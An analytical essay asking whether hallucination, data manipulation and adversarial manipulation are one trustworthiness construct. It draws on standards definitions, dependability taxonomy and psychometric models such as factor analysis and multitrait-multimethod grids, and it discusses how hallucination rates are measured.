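# Measuring trustworthiness in AI systems: are hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation one construct?

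## What trustworthiness means for an AI system

An AI system is trustworthy to the degree that people are justified in relying on it for a stated use. The term took hold in public policy around 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and it has since spread to technical standards, legislation and the test suites researchers use to compare models. These sources generally treat trustworthiness as measurable, and they divide it into parts such as accuracy, robustness, security, fairness, privacy and transparency.

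Some aspects of trustworthiness can be measured by counting. Testers can count how often a system produces false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. They can also tamper with the data that a system learns from or looks up and record how much its behaviour changes, or send it hostile inputs and record how often it fails. Evaluators often report all these results under one heading, sometimes as one number, as if they measured a single underlying quality. Whether they do is partly a statistical question and partly a question of what "trustworthiness" means, which is less settled than one might expect of a term used in law.

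### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude of relying on a system, with or without good reason, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself and doesn't depend on whether anyone relies on it. For example, a sound parachute is trustworthy before anyone has trusted it, and people sometimes trust faulty ones.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) points out that people who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may watch it less closely, while people who underestimate it may disregard good output.

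Several teams have built questionnaires to measure people's attitudes toward large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. De Duro (2025) introduced an index of trust and validated it with 1,000 respondents in the United States. Its two dimensions are a feeling of closeness to the system and a readiness to rely on it. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire specific to health advice.

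A preprint by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, aims to measure how people judge a system's qualities rather than how willing they are to rely on it. Yankouskaya and colleagues took eight qualities from TrustLLM, a benchmark suite for language models, and wrote one questionnaire item for each. They replaced "machine ethics" with compliance with the law because they doubted that ordinary users could judge a machine's ethics. Then 752 people in the United Kingdom, all frequent or dependent users, rated the model they used most on a scale from 0 to 10.

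Answers to every pair of items were correlated, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.67. In the half of the sample set aside for exploration, a single dimension accounted for about 64% of the variation in the answers. Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.90.

These correlations don't show that trustworthiness is one construct, because they run across people, not across systems. A respondent who likes her chatbot may rate it highly on everything, including data security, which she cannot check. More agreeable respondents and those with more confidence in their own abilities did give higher ratings, though self-belief and personality together explained only about a tenth of the variation. The robustness item concerned performance across topics and situations, so no item covered tampering or attack. Every item also began "I trust my primary LLM will…",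 which came close to measuring the attitude that the scale was supposed to leave aside. The result shows that people form a general impression of a model, but not whether a model that rarely makes things up is also hard to attack.

Some philosophers deny that the word "trustworthy" fits machines. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk, might have felt disappointed if he slept in, but he would not have betrayed them. Mark Ryan applied this kind of distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argued that people can rely on an AI system but can't, properly speaking, trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for its actions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, dismissed the group's central phrase, "trustworthy AI", as conceptual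 nonsense in 2019 because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy in his view.

In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that most of the papers they reviewed build on an account of trust between people in organisations, in which a trustworthy person has ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence is an odd thing to look for in software, a complaint also made in one of the papers they reviewed.

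The objection rules out trustworthiness as a kind of moral character. The word still applies to a machine if it means only that there are good grounds for relying on the machine for a stated use. Inspectors, for example, routinely judge whether a lift can be relied on to carry eight people, and that judgement doesn't depend on the lift having goodwill. The use has to be stated because the same model may merit reliance for drafting letters but not for checking drug doses. Questions of motive and blame still apply to the people who build and sell the system. "Trustworthiness" is a better word here than "reliability", mainly because engineers use "reliability" for performance under given conditions, and attackers deliberately change those conditions.

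### Measuring something nobody can see

Trustworthiness is a construct, meaning an attribute that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Hygiene is another example. A restaurant inspector can't see hygiene itself, so she reads the fridge thermometer, swabs a chopping board and looks behind the oven for droppings. Each result is an indicator, an observable measure used as evidence of the construct. In AI testing, the equivalent of her set of checks is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, usually questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers.

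Validity is the question of whether a score means what its users take it to mean. Evidence for it comes in several forms.

- Convergent validity: different measures of the same construct agree. The swabs and the visual inspection pick out the same dirty kitchens.
- Discriminant validity: measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one. If hygiene scores track the price of the menu as closely as they track the swabs, something has gone wrong.
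- Criterion validity: the score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as how many diners fall ill.

A score can be identical every time it is measured and still fail on all of these. A prior question is whether the construct causes its indicators (a reflective model) or is made up of them (a formative model).

Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot on a museum's website whether the café opens on Mondays and gets a fluent but wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that, like this one, assert something false or unsupported. A tester has to state the denominator when reporting it. If visitors ask 200 questions and the chatbot declines 60 and gets 14 wrong, the rate is 7% of the questions but 10% of the answers.

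Next, a prankster edits the public events page that the chatbot consults, and the chatbot starts announcing a free-entry day that doesn't exist. This is data manipulation, the deliberate alteration of data that a system learns from or retrieves. Testers measure how exposed the system is by planting altered data and checking how much of it appears in the answers.

Finally, adversarial manipulation means giving a system input crafted to make it fail while it is in use. For example, someone might word a message so that the chatbot hands out a discount code reserved for staff. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of targets attacked) that produce the failure the attacker wanted. This rate means little unless the tester also states who the attacker is and how many tries they get.

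### How standards and laws define it

*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has the shortest definition, "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The same wording was already in use in May 2020, according to *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, arc42's reference page on the two bodies' earlier AI report. The British Standards Institution lists the ISO/IEC vocabulary as current but under review.

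The ISO/IEC definition specifies what a trustworthy thing can do, but not which qualities enable it to do so. Its notes list fifteen characteristics as examples, from accountability to usability, and explain that different characteristics apply in different contexts. Another note counts measurability as part of being verifiable, so the concept includes measurement. The vocabulary has no rule for stakeholders who disagree or expect too little. "Meets expectations" is therefore a less demanding standard than "merits reliance". For example, a chatbot whose users expect it to make things up, and which verifiably does so, would arguably count as trustworthy.

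ISO/IEC defines "integrity" twice. For data, it means that nobody has altered the data without authority since their creation, transmission or storage. For systems, it means accuracy and completeness. The same word therefore covers freedom from tampering and freedom from error, but under separate definitions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The committee took this entry from the AI terminology standard but changed "any" circumstances to "a variety of" them. The change matters to testers because they can list a variety of circumstances, but no finite test can cover every one. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system. This definition fits the prankster who edits a web page, but it fits the discount-code hunter less well because the museum invited him to type whatever he liked.

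The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead describes trustworthy AI through seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary base for the rest, and accountability and transparency as cutting across all of them. It borrows several definitions from the international vocabulary, including those of accuracy and robustness, but adds its own warning that these two can be in tension. If so, at least some improvements in one will reduce the other, which one wouldn't expect if both measured the same quality.

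The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) says that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and that none of these is sufficient alone. It spells this out in seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. It gives them equal importance but acknowledges that they may conflict in practice. Under this definition, a trustworthy system has to meet every requirement and can't make up for doing badly on one by doing well on another.

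Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers only engineering properties. Providers must design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain consistent performance in all three throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article treats errors, faults and inconsistencies as matters of robustness, and deliberate attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, as matters of cybersecurity. It does not combine the three properties into a single score, so a provider cannot offset weak cybersecurity with extra accuracy. It also does not set a numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level. In 2023, the Commission had already asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail, and its request listed accuracy, robustness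 and cybersecurity as separate pieces of work.

Sorting the museum's three mishaps under the headings in each document gives the following picture.

| Document | False answer | Tampered data | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| International vocabulary (2022) | Accuracy | Integrity of data | Security, robustness |
| NIST framework (2023) | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient |
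| EU expert group (2019) | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Accuracy | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |

The drafters of the standards group the same failures under one heading, two, or more. None of them offers data to support the grouping, and they didn't need to, because legal and managerial headings have to be convenient for the people who do the checking. The standards therefore can't be used as evidence that accuracy and resistance to attack belong together.

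### What researchers do with the word

Academic papers use the term even more loosely. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026, searched the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 onwards. The word "trustworthiness" occurred in 241 papers. Only 43 passed the screening, which excluded papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

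The definitions in those 43 papers fall into seven families. The largest, with eleven papers, treats transparency as the foundation of trustworthiness. Nine papers rely on existing models from trust research or on the NIST and ISO definitions. Only three base trustworthiness on justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness, which is the sense closest to meriting trust for a stated use. Mehrotra and colleagues also match the papers against the international vocabulary and find a similar imbalance, with transparency appearing in 21 papers, robustness in four and security in four.

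Methods of measurement vary just as widely. Nine papers used technical scores such as precision and recall. Seven looked at reliance, for instance by checking whether participants' answers agreed with the AI's. Others used rating scales, interviews, documentation or role-play. Mehrotra and colleagues object that the field conflates trust with trustworthiness in these measurements. Reliance studies, for example, measure whether participants go along with the AI's answer, not whether the answer deserves their trust.

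Of the 43 papers in the review, 34 (79%) reported no explicit attempt to verify or validate their approach. Verifying means producing objective evidence that a system has the specified quality, and validating means confirming it under real conditions of use. The review's discussion section understates this finding as "nearly half". The other nine papers worked in controlled settings and most often used surveys. I would not apply the percentage to hallucination and attack benchmarks, because the review left out the large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, as its authors acknowledge.

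Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues mapped 2,006 publications on language models and examined the 68 with some form of "trust" in the abstract. Of these, 18 contained an explicit or implicit definition, though the true share may be higher because some of the other 50 were behind paywalls. In one of the 18, trustworthiness means being fit for direct deployment in the real world and resilient under adversarial conditions. In another, it means being able to avoid false or misleading responses by recognising when there is too little evidence to answer. A system could satisfy one of these definitions while failing the other.

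### Faults, errors and failures

Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They also give a definition that is easier to test, the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They consider dependability essentially equivalent in its goals to "trustworthiness" as security researchers then used the term.

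Their scheme is a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. A fault may lie dormant for years, and the failure of one component can act as a fault in the next.

A hospital's AI assistant answers questions from drug leaflets, and a typist has entered 50 mg instead of 5 mg in one of them (a fault, dormant until someone asks about that drug). When a nurse asks, the assistant loads the wrong figure into its working text (an error), and the wrong dose appears on her screen (a failure). If another program reads that dose and prepares an order, the failure becomes a fault for that program.

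Avizienis and his co-authors classify faults along several dimensions, including whether someone acted with malice. The typist's slip was accidental. If a saboteur had changed the figure, the fault would have been malicious, but the error and the failure could have been identical. The same is true of a saboteur who leaves the leaflets alone and types in a message that steers the assistant towards the wrong dose. This kind of attack also needs a vulnerability, which in this scheme is an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm.

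The three measures sit at different points on this chain. A hallucination is a failure of content, and typically an unsignalled one, since nothing on the screen warns the nurse. Data manipulation is a malicious fault. An attacker can introduce it during development by altering training data, or during operation by altering documents that the system retrieves. Adversarial manipulation is also a malicious fault, but it always comes from outside while the system is running. All three are relevant to trustworthiness, but a list of them mixes one kind of failure with two kinds of fault.

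Hallucination rates and attack success rates measure different things. A hallucination rate measures how often a system makes false or unsupported statements, whatever the cause, usually on ordinary questions. An attack success rate measures how often attacks produce the failure the attacker wanted, which might be a leaked password or a forbidden instruction with nothing false in it. This is an estimate of P(failure | attack), the probability of failure given an attack. Testing the system alone cannot show how often attacks occur.

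The measures can also overlap. If someone plants a false dose in a leaflet and the assistant repeats it, one tester will log a successful manipulation. Another may log a hallucination if her rule compares answers with the truth, but not if it compares them with the leaflet. Scores that partly count the same events will correlate to some extent for that reason alone.

Hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation could still have a common cause, even though they are different kinds of event. A model whose training did little to make its answers depend on good evidence might fail on plain questions, doctored documents and manipulative messages, and so score badly on all three measures.

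## What it would take for three measures to share one construct

The three scores might have a common cause, they might be parts that people add up, or they might come from three distinct but related properties. Statisticians can write each of these claims as an equation. In the formulas below, a high score means few hallucinations, little change after tampering or few successful attacks.

### One cause with three effects

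In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators:

x_i = λ_i·η + ε_i

Here x_i is a system's score on test i, and η (eta) is how much of the construct the system has. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how strongly the construct affects that score. The term ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, from luck to quirks of the test. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) illustrates the model with job autonomy. An employee who feels free at work will tend to agree that she does the work in her own way and that she makes her own decisions, because the same feeling causes both answers.

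Suppose that researchers have standardised η and the scores, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the ε terms are unrelated to η and to one another. The correlation of two standardised scores is the average of their product. Multiplying out (λ_i·η + ε_i)(λ_j·η + ε_j) gives four terms, three of which average to zero. The fourth is λ_i·λ_j times the average of η², which is 1. So:

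correlation of x_i and x_j = λ_i·λ_j

If hallucination loaded on the shared construct at 0.8, data manipulation at 0.7 and adversarial manipulation at 0.6, hallucination would correlate at 0.56 with data manipulation and at 0.48 with adversarial manipulation. The two kinds of manipulation would correlate at 0.42.

Because the construct exists apart from its tests, researchers can swap one test for another. *Indexing vs. Measuring* compares the construct to temperature, which makes the fluid in a thermometer expand. A different thermometer may be more or less precise, but the temperature stays the same.

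### Parts of a total

In a formative model the arrows run the other way, from the indicators to the construct:

η = Σ γ_i·x_i + ζ

Each γ_i (gamma) is the weight of one indicator, and ζ (zeta) covers whatever else contributes to the construct. Under this equation, the indicators may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, as Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015) explain in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*. Dropping an indicator, however, may change the meaning of the construct.

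A familiar example is the score that the doctor Virginia Apgar devised for newborns in the early 1950s. A midwife or doctor rates heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour as 0, 1 or 2, then adds the ratings for a total out of 10. The total helps staff decide which babies need attention, and could do so even if the five signs were unrelated. Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025), in *Measuring clinical findings*, credit the score with pioneering a family of clinical indexes whose parts need not be alike or lie on one dimension.

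The five signs are not interchangeable. In *Assessing the postnatal condition*, Mense, Nögel and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,093 newborns, most of them very premature, using a version of the score adapted to babies already receiving treatment. They counted the interventions, such as oxygen or chest compressions, that each baby was receiving five minutes after birth. The strength of the correlation with that count was 0.52 for chest movement at one minute and 0.21 for skin colour.

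In practice the five Apgar signs influence each other. A slow heart pumps less blood, which affects colour and muscle tone, and Apgar herself regarded colour as a delayed sign of breathing and heart rate, according to *The Apgar score and race*. One could even argue that lack of oxygen is a common cause of all five, which would make the score partly reflective. A formative model therefore allows its parts to correlate but doesn't require it. By contrast, *Construction and Preliminary Validation of a Multidimensional Physical Health Assessment System* reports that 74 of 78 pairs of indicators in a Chinese index of preschool children's health correlated below 0.30 in either direction.

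The Apgar score has no ζ, because the total is exactly the sum of its parts. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, calls such a total a composite and distinguishes it from a model in which observed causes affect a separate variable that also has other causes. A trustworthiness score with published weights would be a composite.

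### Three related constructs

Between one common cause and a mere total lies the possibility of three constructs that correlate. Children who read well also tend to be good at arithmetic, but teachers don't conclude that reading and arithmetic are the same skill. If φ (phi) is the correlation between two constructs, then a test of one and a test of the other correlate at

λ_i·λ_j·φ

Suppose researchers have two tests of hallucination and two of data manipulation, each with a loading of 0.8, and that φ is 0.5. The two hallucination tests will correlate at 0.64, but a hallucination test and a data-manipulation test will correlate at only 0.32. If φ were 1, both correlations would be 0.64 and there would be no reason to distinguish two constructs.

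A positive φ can have many explanations. A company that spends heavily on testing may reduce hallucinations and successful attacks through the work of two separate teams. Indicators can also affect one another directly or depend on partly overlapping processes. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) count both among the legitimate alternatives to a reflective model. Both seem plausible here, since a planted falsehood that a system repeats may also count as a hallucination.

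### Why three scores can't settle the question

An evaluator with one score for each of the three components has three correlations. A one-factor model, meaning a reflective model with a single latent factor, has three unknown loadings, and she can solve for them exactly:

λ_1² = r_12·r_13 / r_23

Putting in the correlations from the first example gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ_1 is 0.8, as it should be. But the model also fits quite different correlations perfectly. For example, correlations of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give loadings of about 0.87, 0.58 and 0.35. A few patterns do rule the model out. If the correlations were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, one loading would have to be 1.28, which is impossible for a standardised score, and no single factor can produce two positive correlations and one negative. But because the model fits nearly every set of positive correlations, a perfect fit gives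 it little support.

Testing the model requires more observed correlations than unknowns. The difference is the degrees of freedom, and each one is a way the model could fail to fit the data.

| Tests and model | Correlations | Unknowns | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, one factor | 3 | 3 loadings | 0 |
| Four tests, one factor | 6 | 4 loadings | 2 |
| Six tests, one factor | 15 | 6 loadings | 9 |
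| Six tests, three correlated factors | 15 | 6 loadings, 3 factor correlations | 6 |

With four tests, the one-factor model requires r_12·r_34, r_13·r_24 and r_14·r_23 to be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. Setting three products equal imposes two independent constraints, which account for the model's two degrees of freedom.

With six tests, two for each component, a one-factor model can be compared directly with a three-factor model. The one-factor model is the three-factor model with all three correlations between factors (φ) fixed at 1, so it has three more degrees of freedom. If fixing the correlations makes the fit much worse, that is evidence against a single construct.

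Some analysts would then add a general trustworthiness factor above the three. That adds three new loadings to explain three values of φ, so the original problem recurs at the higher level, and the general factor will fit almost any data. Testing it would take at least a fourth component.

The number of systems matters as well as the number of tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 language models, a large sample for this kind of work. With 53 independent systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.68. Systems from one developer often share data and code, so the real uncertainty is greater. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families.

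Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether one factor or several better predicted how 81 language models responded to each of 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful or forbidden content. In the single-factor model, one tendency to refuse lay behind every answer. The three-factor model had separate but correlated tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. They fitted both models to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest. The best single-factor model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322, against 0.258 for the three-factor model. If refusal of harmful requests involves more than one tendency, more evidence is needed to support a single construct that also covers factual accuracy and tampered data.

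Good fit is only limited evidence for a shared construct. Edwards points out that correlated scores may be formative indicators that happen to agree, and that uncorrelated scores may just be bad tests of a real construct. Correlations can be evidence against a particular reflective model, but they can't show whether the construct causes the scores or is formed from them.

### When capability looks like trustworthiness

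Suppose that hallucination scores and resistance to attack correlate at 0.5 across systems. This could be because larger and better-trained systems do better at almost everything. To check, an analyst can compute the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores, x and y, after she removes what a third, c, predicts about each:

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc·r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

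If two scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with general capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement. If each score correlated with capability at only 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and capability would not fully explain the agreement.

The answer depends on measuring capability well. Suppose each measure correlates at 0.7 with true capability, but a fifth of the variance in the capability test is noise. The observed correlations with capability then fall to about 0.63, and the partial correlation between measures rises to 0.18. An analyst could mistake this partial correlation for evidence of trustworthiness when it comes entirely from noise in the test.

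Controlling for capability can also remove too much. A system has to understand a drug leaflet before it can notice that a dose looks wrong, so some capability may be part of what makes a system merit reliance. Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability when they compared concepts. They suggest that future work could remove the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation. But if many of those benchmarks measured trustworthiness, that component would capture trustworthiness too. It would be safer to control for a capability score from separate tests.

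If the three measures are only weakly correlated after a sound correction for capability, they may still have a common cause, but there would be no evidence that it is anything other than capability.

### Separating the property from the test format

Scores can also agree because the tests resemble one another. Two multiple-choice tests both reward a system that is good at picking options, whatever the questions are about. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this. Researchers measure every trait by every method and compare the correlations.

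A tester could run each of the three measures in two formats, one where the system picks from a list of answers and one where it writes freely and a second language model judges the result. That makes six tests. The invented correlations below are for a case where every test loads 0.7 on its construct and 0.5 on its format, the formats are unrelated, and the three constructs correlate at 0.4.

| | Hallucination, multiple choice | Data manipulation, multiple choice | Adversarial manipulation, multiple choice |
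|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, multiple choice | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Data manipulation, multiple choice | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial manipulation, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Hallucination, free text | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Data manipulation, free text | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial manipulation, free text | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

In the bottom half of the grid, where the formats differ, tests of the same component correlate at 0.49, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests of different components correlate at only 0.20, which is evidence of discriminant validity. In the top half, where every test is multiple choice, all the correlations are 0.45. The shared format accounts for the increase from 0.20 to 0.45, so an evaluator who used only multiple choice might wrongly conclude that the tests measure a single construct.

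Six tests are enough to interpret such a grid but not to estimate everything in it. They give fifteen correlations, and there are just as many unknowns: six loadings on constructs, six loadings on formats and three correlations between constructs. Adding a third format would give nine tests and 36 correlations, with 21 unknowns.

Existing benchmarks rarely form a complete grid, because different teams built them for different purposes. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared correlations within and between groups. They also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

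### Whether the common cause has to exist

Even a full grid contains only correlations, and psychologists disagree about how far correlations can establish what a test measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws relating it to other constructs and to observations. A test gains support when its scores behave as the network predicts. A network for trustworthiness might predict that high-scoring systems cause fewer incidents in use, that scores fall when developers train on worse data, and that scores don't depend on how politely a system writes.

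Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a stricter and simpler criterion, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider the validity theory of the time too concerned with meaning and correlation, and put existence and causation first.

The difference matters when a score fits the network for the wrong reason. Newer systems may hallucinate less, resist well-known attacks and cause fewer incidents. Release date would then correlate with much of what a trustworthiness score should correlate with, without measuring trustworthiness. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can fairly answer that a more detailed network would rule out release date, for instance by including a comparison of two systems released on the same day. But Schimmack complains in *The Validation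 Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the advice to test a network quantitatively, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

Borsboom's demand is hard to meet because nobody can inspect an attribute directly to confirm that it exists. Researchers need evidence about how the attribute produces the scores, and comparing many systems provides only part of it. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), an earlier paper by the same three psychologists, argues that a causal claim about differences between individuals doesn't automatically hold within one individual. By the same reasoning, a correlation between scores across fifty AI systems doesn't show that changing one system would make its scores change together.

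Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can copy a system, retrain one copy and give both copies the same tests. If retraining aimed at weighing evidence improved all three scores, even on tests unlike the training material, that would be better evidence of a common cause than any table of correlations. Borsboom's standard is the right one for deciding whether the three measures share a construct, but a buyer who only wants to predict incidents can use a weaker one.

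### Whether an index measures anything

Formative constructs fail Borsboom's test almost by definition, because they do not cause their indicators. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox defended them in 1991, arguing that indicators which determine a construct need not correlate and that dropping one drops part of the construct.

Edwards thinks formative measurement is a fallacy. His first complaint is that the combined score is ambiguous. Survey designers avoid questions that ask for one rating of three different things, and he sees no improvement in asking three questions and merging the answers. A middling trustworthiness score could mean middling results on everything or excellent accuracy with poor security.

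He also objects that the data can't determine the weights. In η = Σ γ_i·x_i + ζ, η is unobserved, so however many indicators there are, the γs have no unique solution until researchers add at least two reflective measures, which depend on η. The choice of those measures then affects what η means. A hospital and a bank might both call η trustworthiness, but if the hospital chose measures of patient harm, false answers might get most of the weight, while if the bank chose measures of stolen money, hostile inputs might.

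Formative models also treat each indicator as free of error. A hallucination rate of 10% from 200 answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the model has no term for it. Finally, Edwards argues that a part can't cause the whole it belongs to, because cause and effect must be distinct.

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, reach a milder conclusion, advising researchers to choose reflective measurement whenever possible. Bollen, this time with Adamantios Diamantopoulos, replies to the backlash in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (2017). The indicators they defend directly affect a latent variable. Job loss and divorce, for example, can cause stress, which is a state distinct from either event, so the objection about parts and wholes doesn't apply to such cases.

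It does apply to composites, but they can be described without causal language. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* gives the example of population change, which equals births minus deaths plus net migration. This is true by definition, and demographers use the total without supposing that it causes births. Measuring each part with several tests before combining them is a practical answer to the objection about error, though Edwards favours alternatives that use reflective measures.

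*The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or an authority decrees which criteria make up the construct. That seems a fair description of a trustworthiness score assembled from three components. It needn't be a criticism if whoever defines the score gives reasons for the choice of components and weights, and doesn't present the total as a discovery about the systems.

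### What each model predicts

The models lead to different expectations for hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation.

| Model | Correlations across systems | After controlling for capability and format | When developers improve one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common construct | All three components correlate, and one factor fits two tests of each | Substantial correlations remain | The others improve if the change acts on the common cause, but not if it only patches one weakness |
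| Three correlated constructs | Tests of the same component agree more than their loadings on a single factor would allow | Agreement within each component remains; agreement between them may shrink | The others may or may not improve |
| Formative index | Any pattern | Any pattern | The total rises by that component's weight, even if the others stay put |
| Capability alone | All three components correlate | Little agreement between components remains | The others improve if the system has become more capable in general |

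A formative model is compatible with any correlations among the three measures, so correlations can't confirm it. An index has to be justified by how people use it.

The condition in the reflective row could fail because of how developers train their systems. Suppose developers train a hospital assistant to stick closely to the leaflets it retrieves. It will probably make fewer unsupported statements, but it may also be more likely to repeat a false dose planted in a leaflet. If many developers did this to different degrees, hallucination scores and data-manipulation scores could correlate negatively across systems. If resistance to hostile inputs still correlated positively with both, no single factor could produce the pattern, and three scores would be enough to show this.

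## How hallucination rates are measured

Researchers use "hallucination" both for answers that disagree with the facts and for answers that disagree with a text the system was given to work from. Training a hospital assistant to stick closely to its leaflets may lower the second hallucination rate without changing the first. Either rate also depends on which questions the testers chose, how they treated an "I don't know", and what they divided the number of hallucinations by.

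### Facts and source texts

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text. If a typist enters 50 mg instead of 5 mg in a leaflet, an assistant that repeats the 50 mg is faithful to the leaflet but wrong. If the assistant instead gives the correct 5 mg from its training, a tester who compares answers only with the leaflet will record the unfaithful answer as a hallucination.

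In February 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. Shao (2025) uses the case in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to show how a system can produce a confident falsehood when nobody intends to mislead. The summary was presumably faithful to its source, which was a joke. If someone had planted the story to fool the search engine, the case would have been data manipulation.

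Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a slightly different distinction. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3's answer when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten separate trials, the model answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the prompt and has one D.

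Some theorists define hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a statement is a fact if it appears in the range of documents that the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. This definition makes the mathematics tractable, but a true statement about a private person would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia didn't contain it.

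Testers usually measure factuality with a closed-book test, in which the model answers from memory and they compare its answer with the facts. To measure faithfulness, they give the model a document and ask for a summary or an answer based on it. Any claim the document doesn't support counts against the model, even if it's true.

### From a question to a label

A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the choice of questions than on the choice of model. Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when researchers asked about topics with broad scientific consensus, well below the rates in earlier work. To learn how often its chatbot misleads visitors, the museum from the earlier example should sample the questions visitors ask, in roughly the proportions they ask them.

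Next, the testers collect the system's answers. They decide whether it may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether to use the public website or the programming interface (API) that developers use. Companies sometimes dispute these choices. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' questions before the 2026 midterm elections. An Anthropic spokesman objected that part of the test used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers from both the website and the API and found them comparable.

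Testers label each answer right, wrong or abstained. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark of short factual questions that uses these labels, calling the third "not attempted". Short questions with a single answer are easy to label, but a page of advice may contain twenty separate claims. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that the page contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Testers could therefore report a rate of 2% for a system if they count false claims, or 33% if they count answers that contain one.

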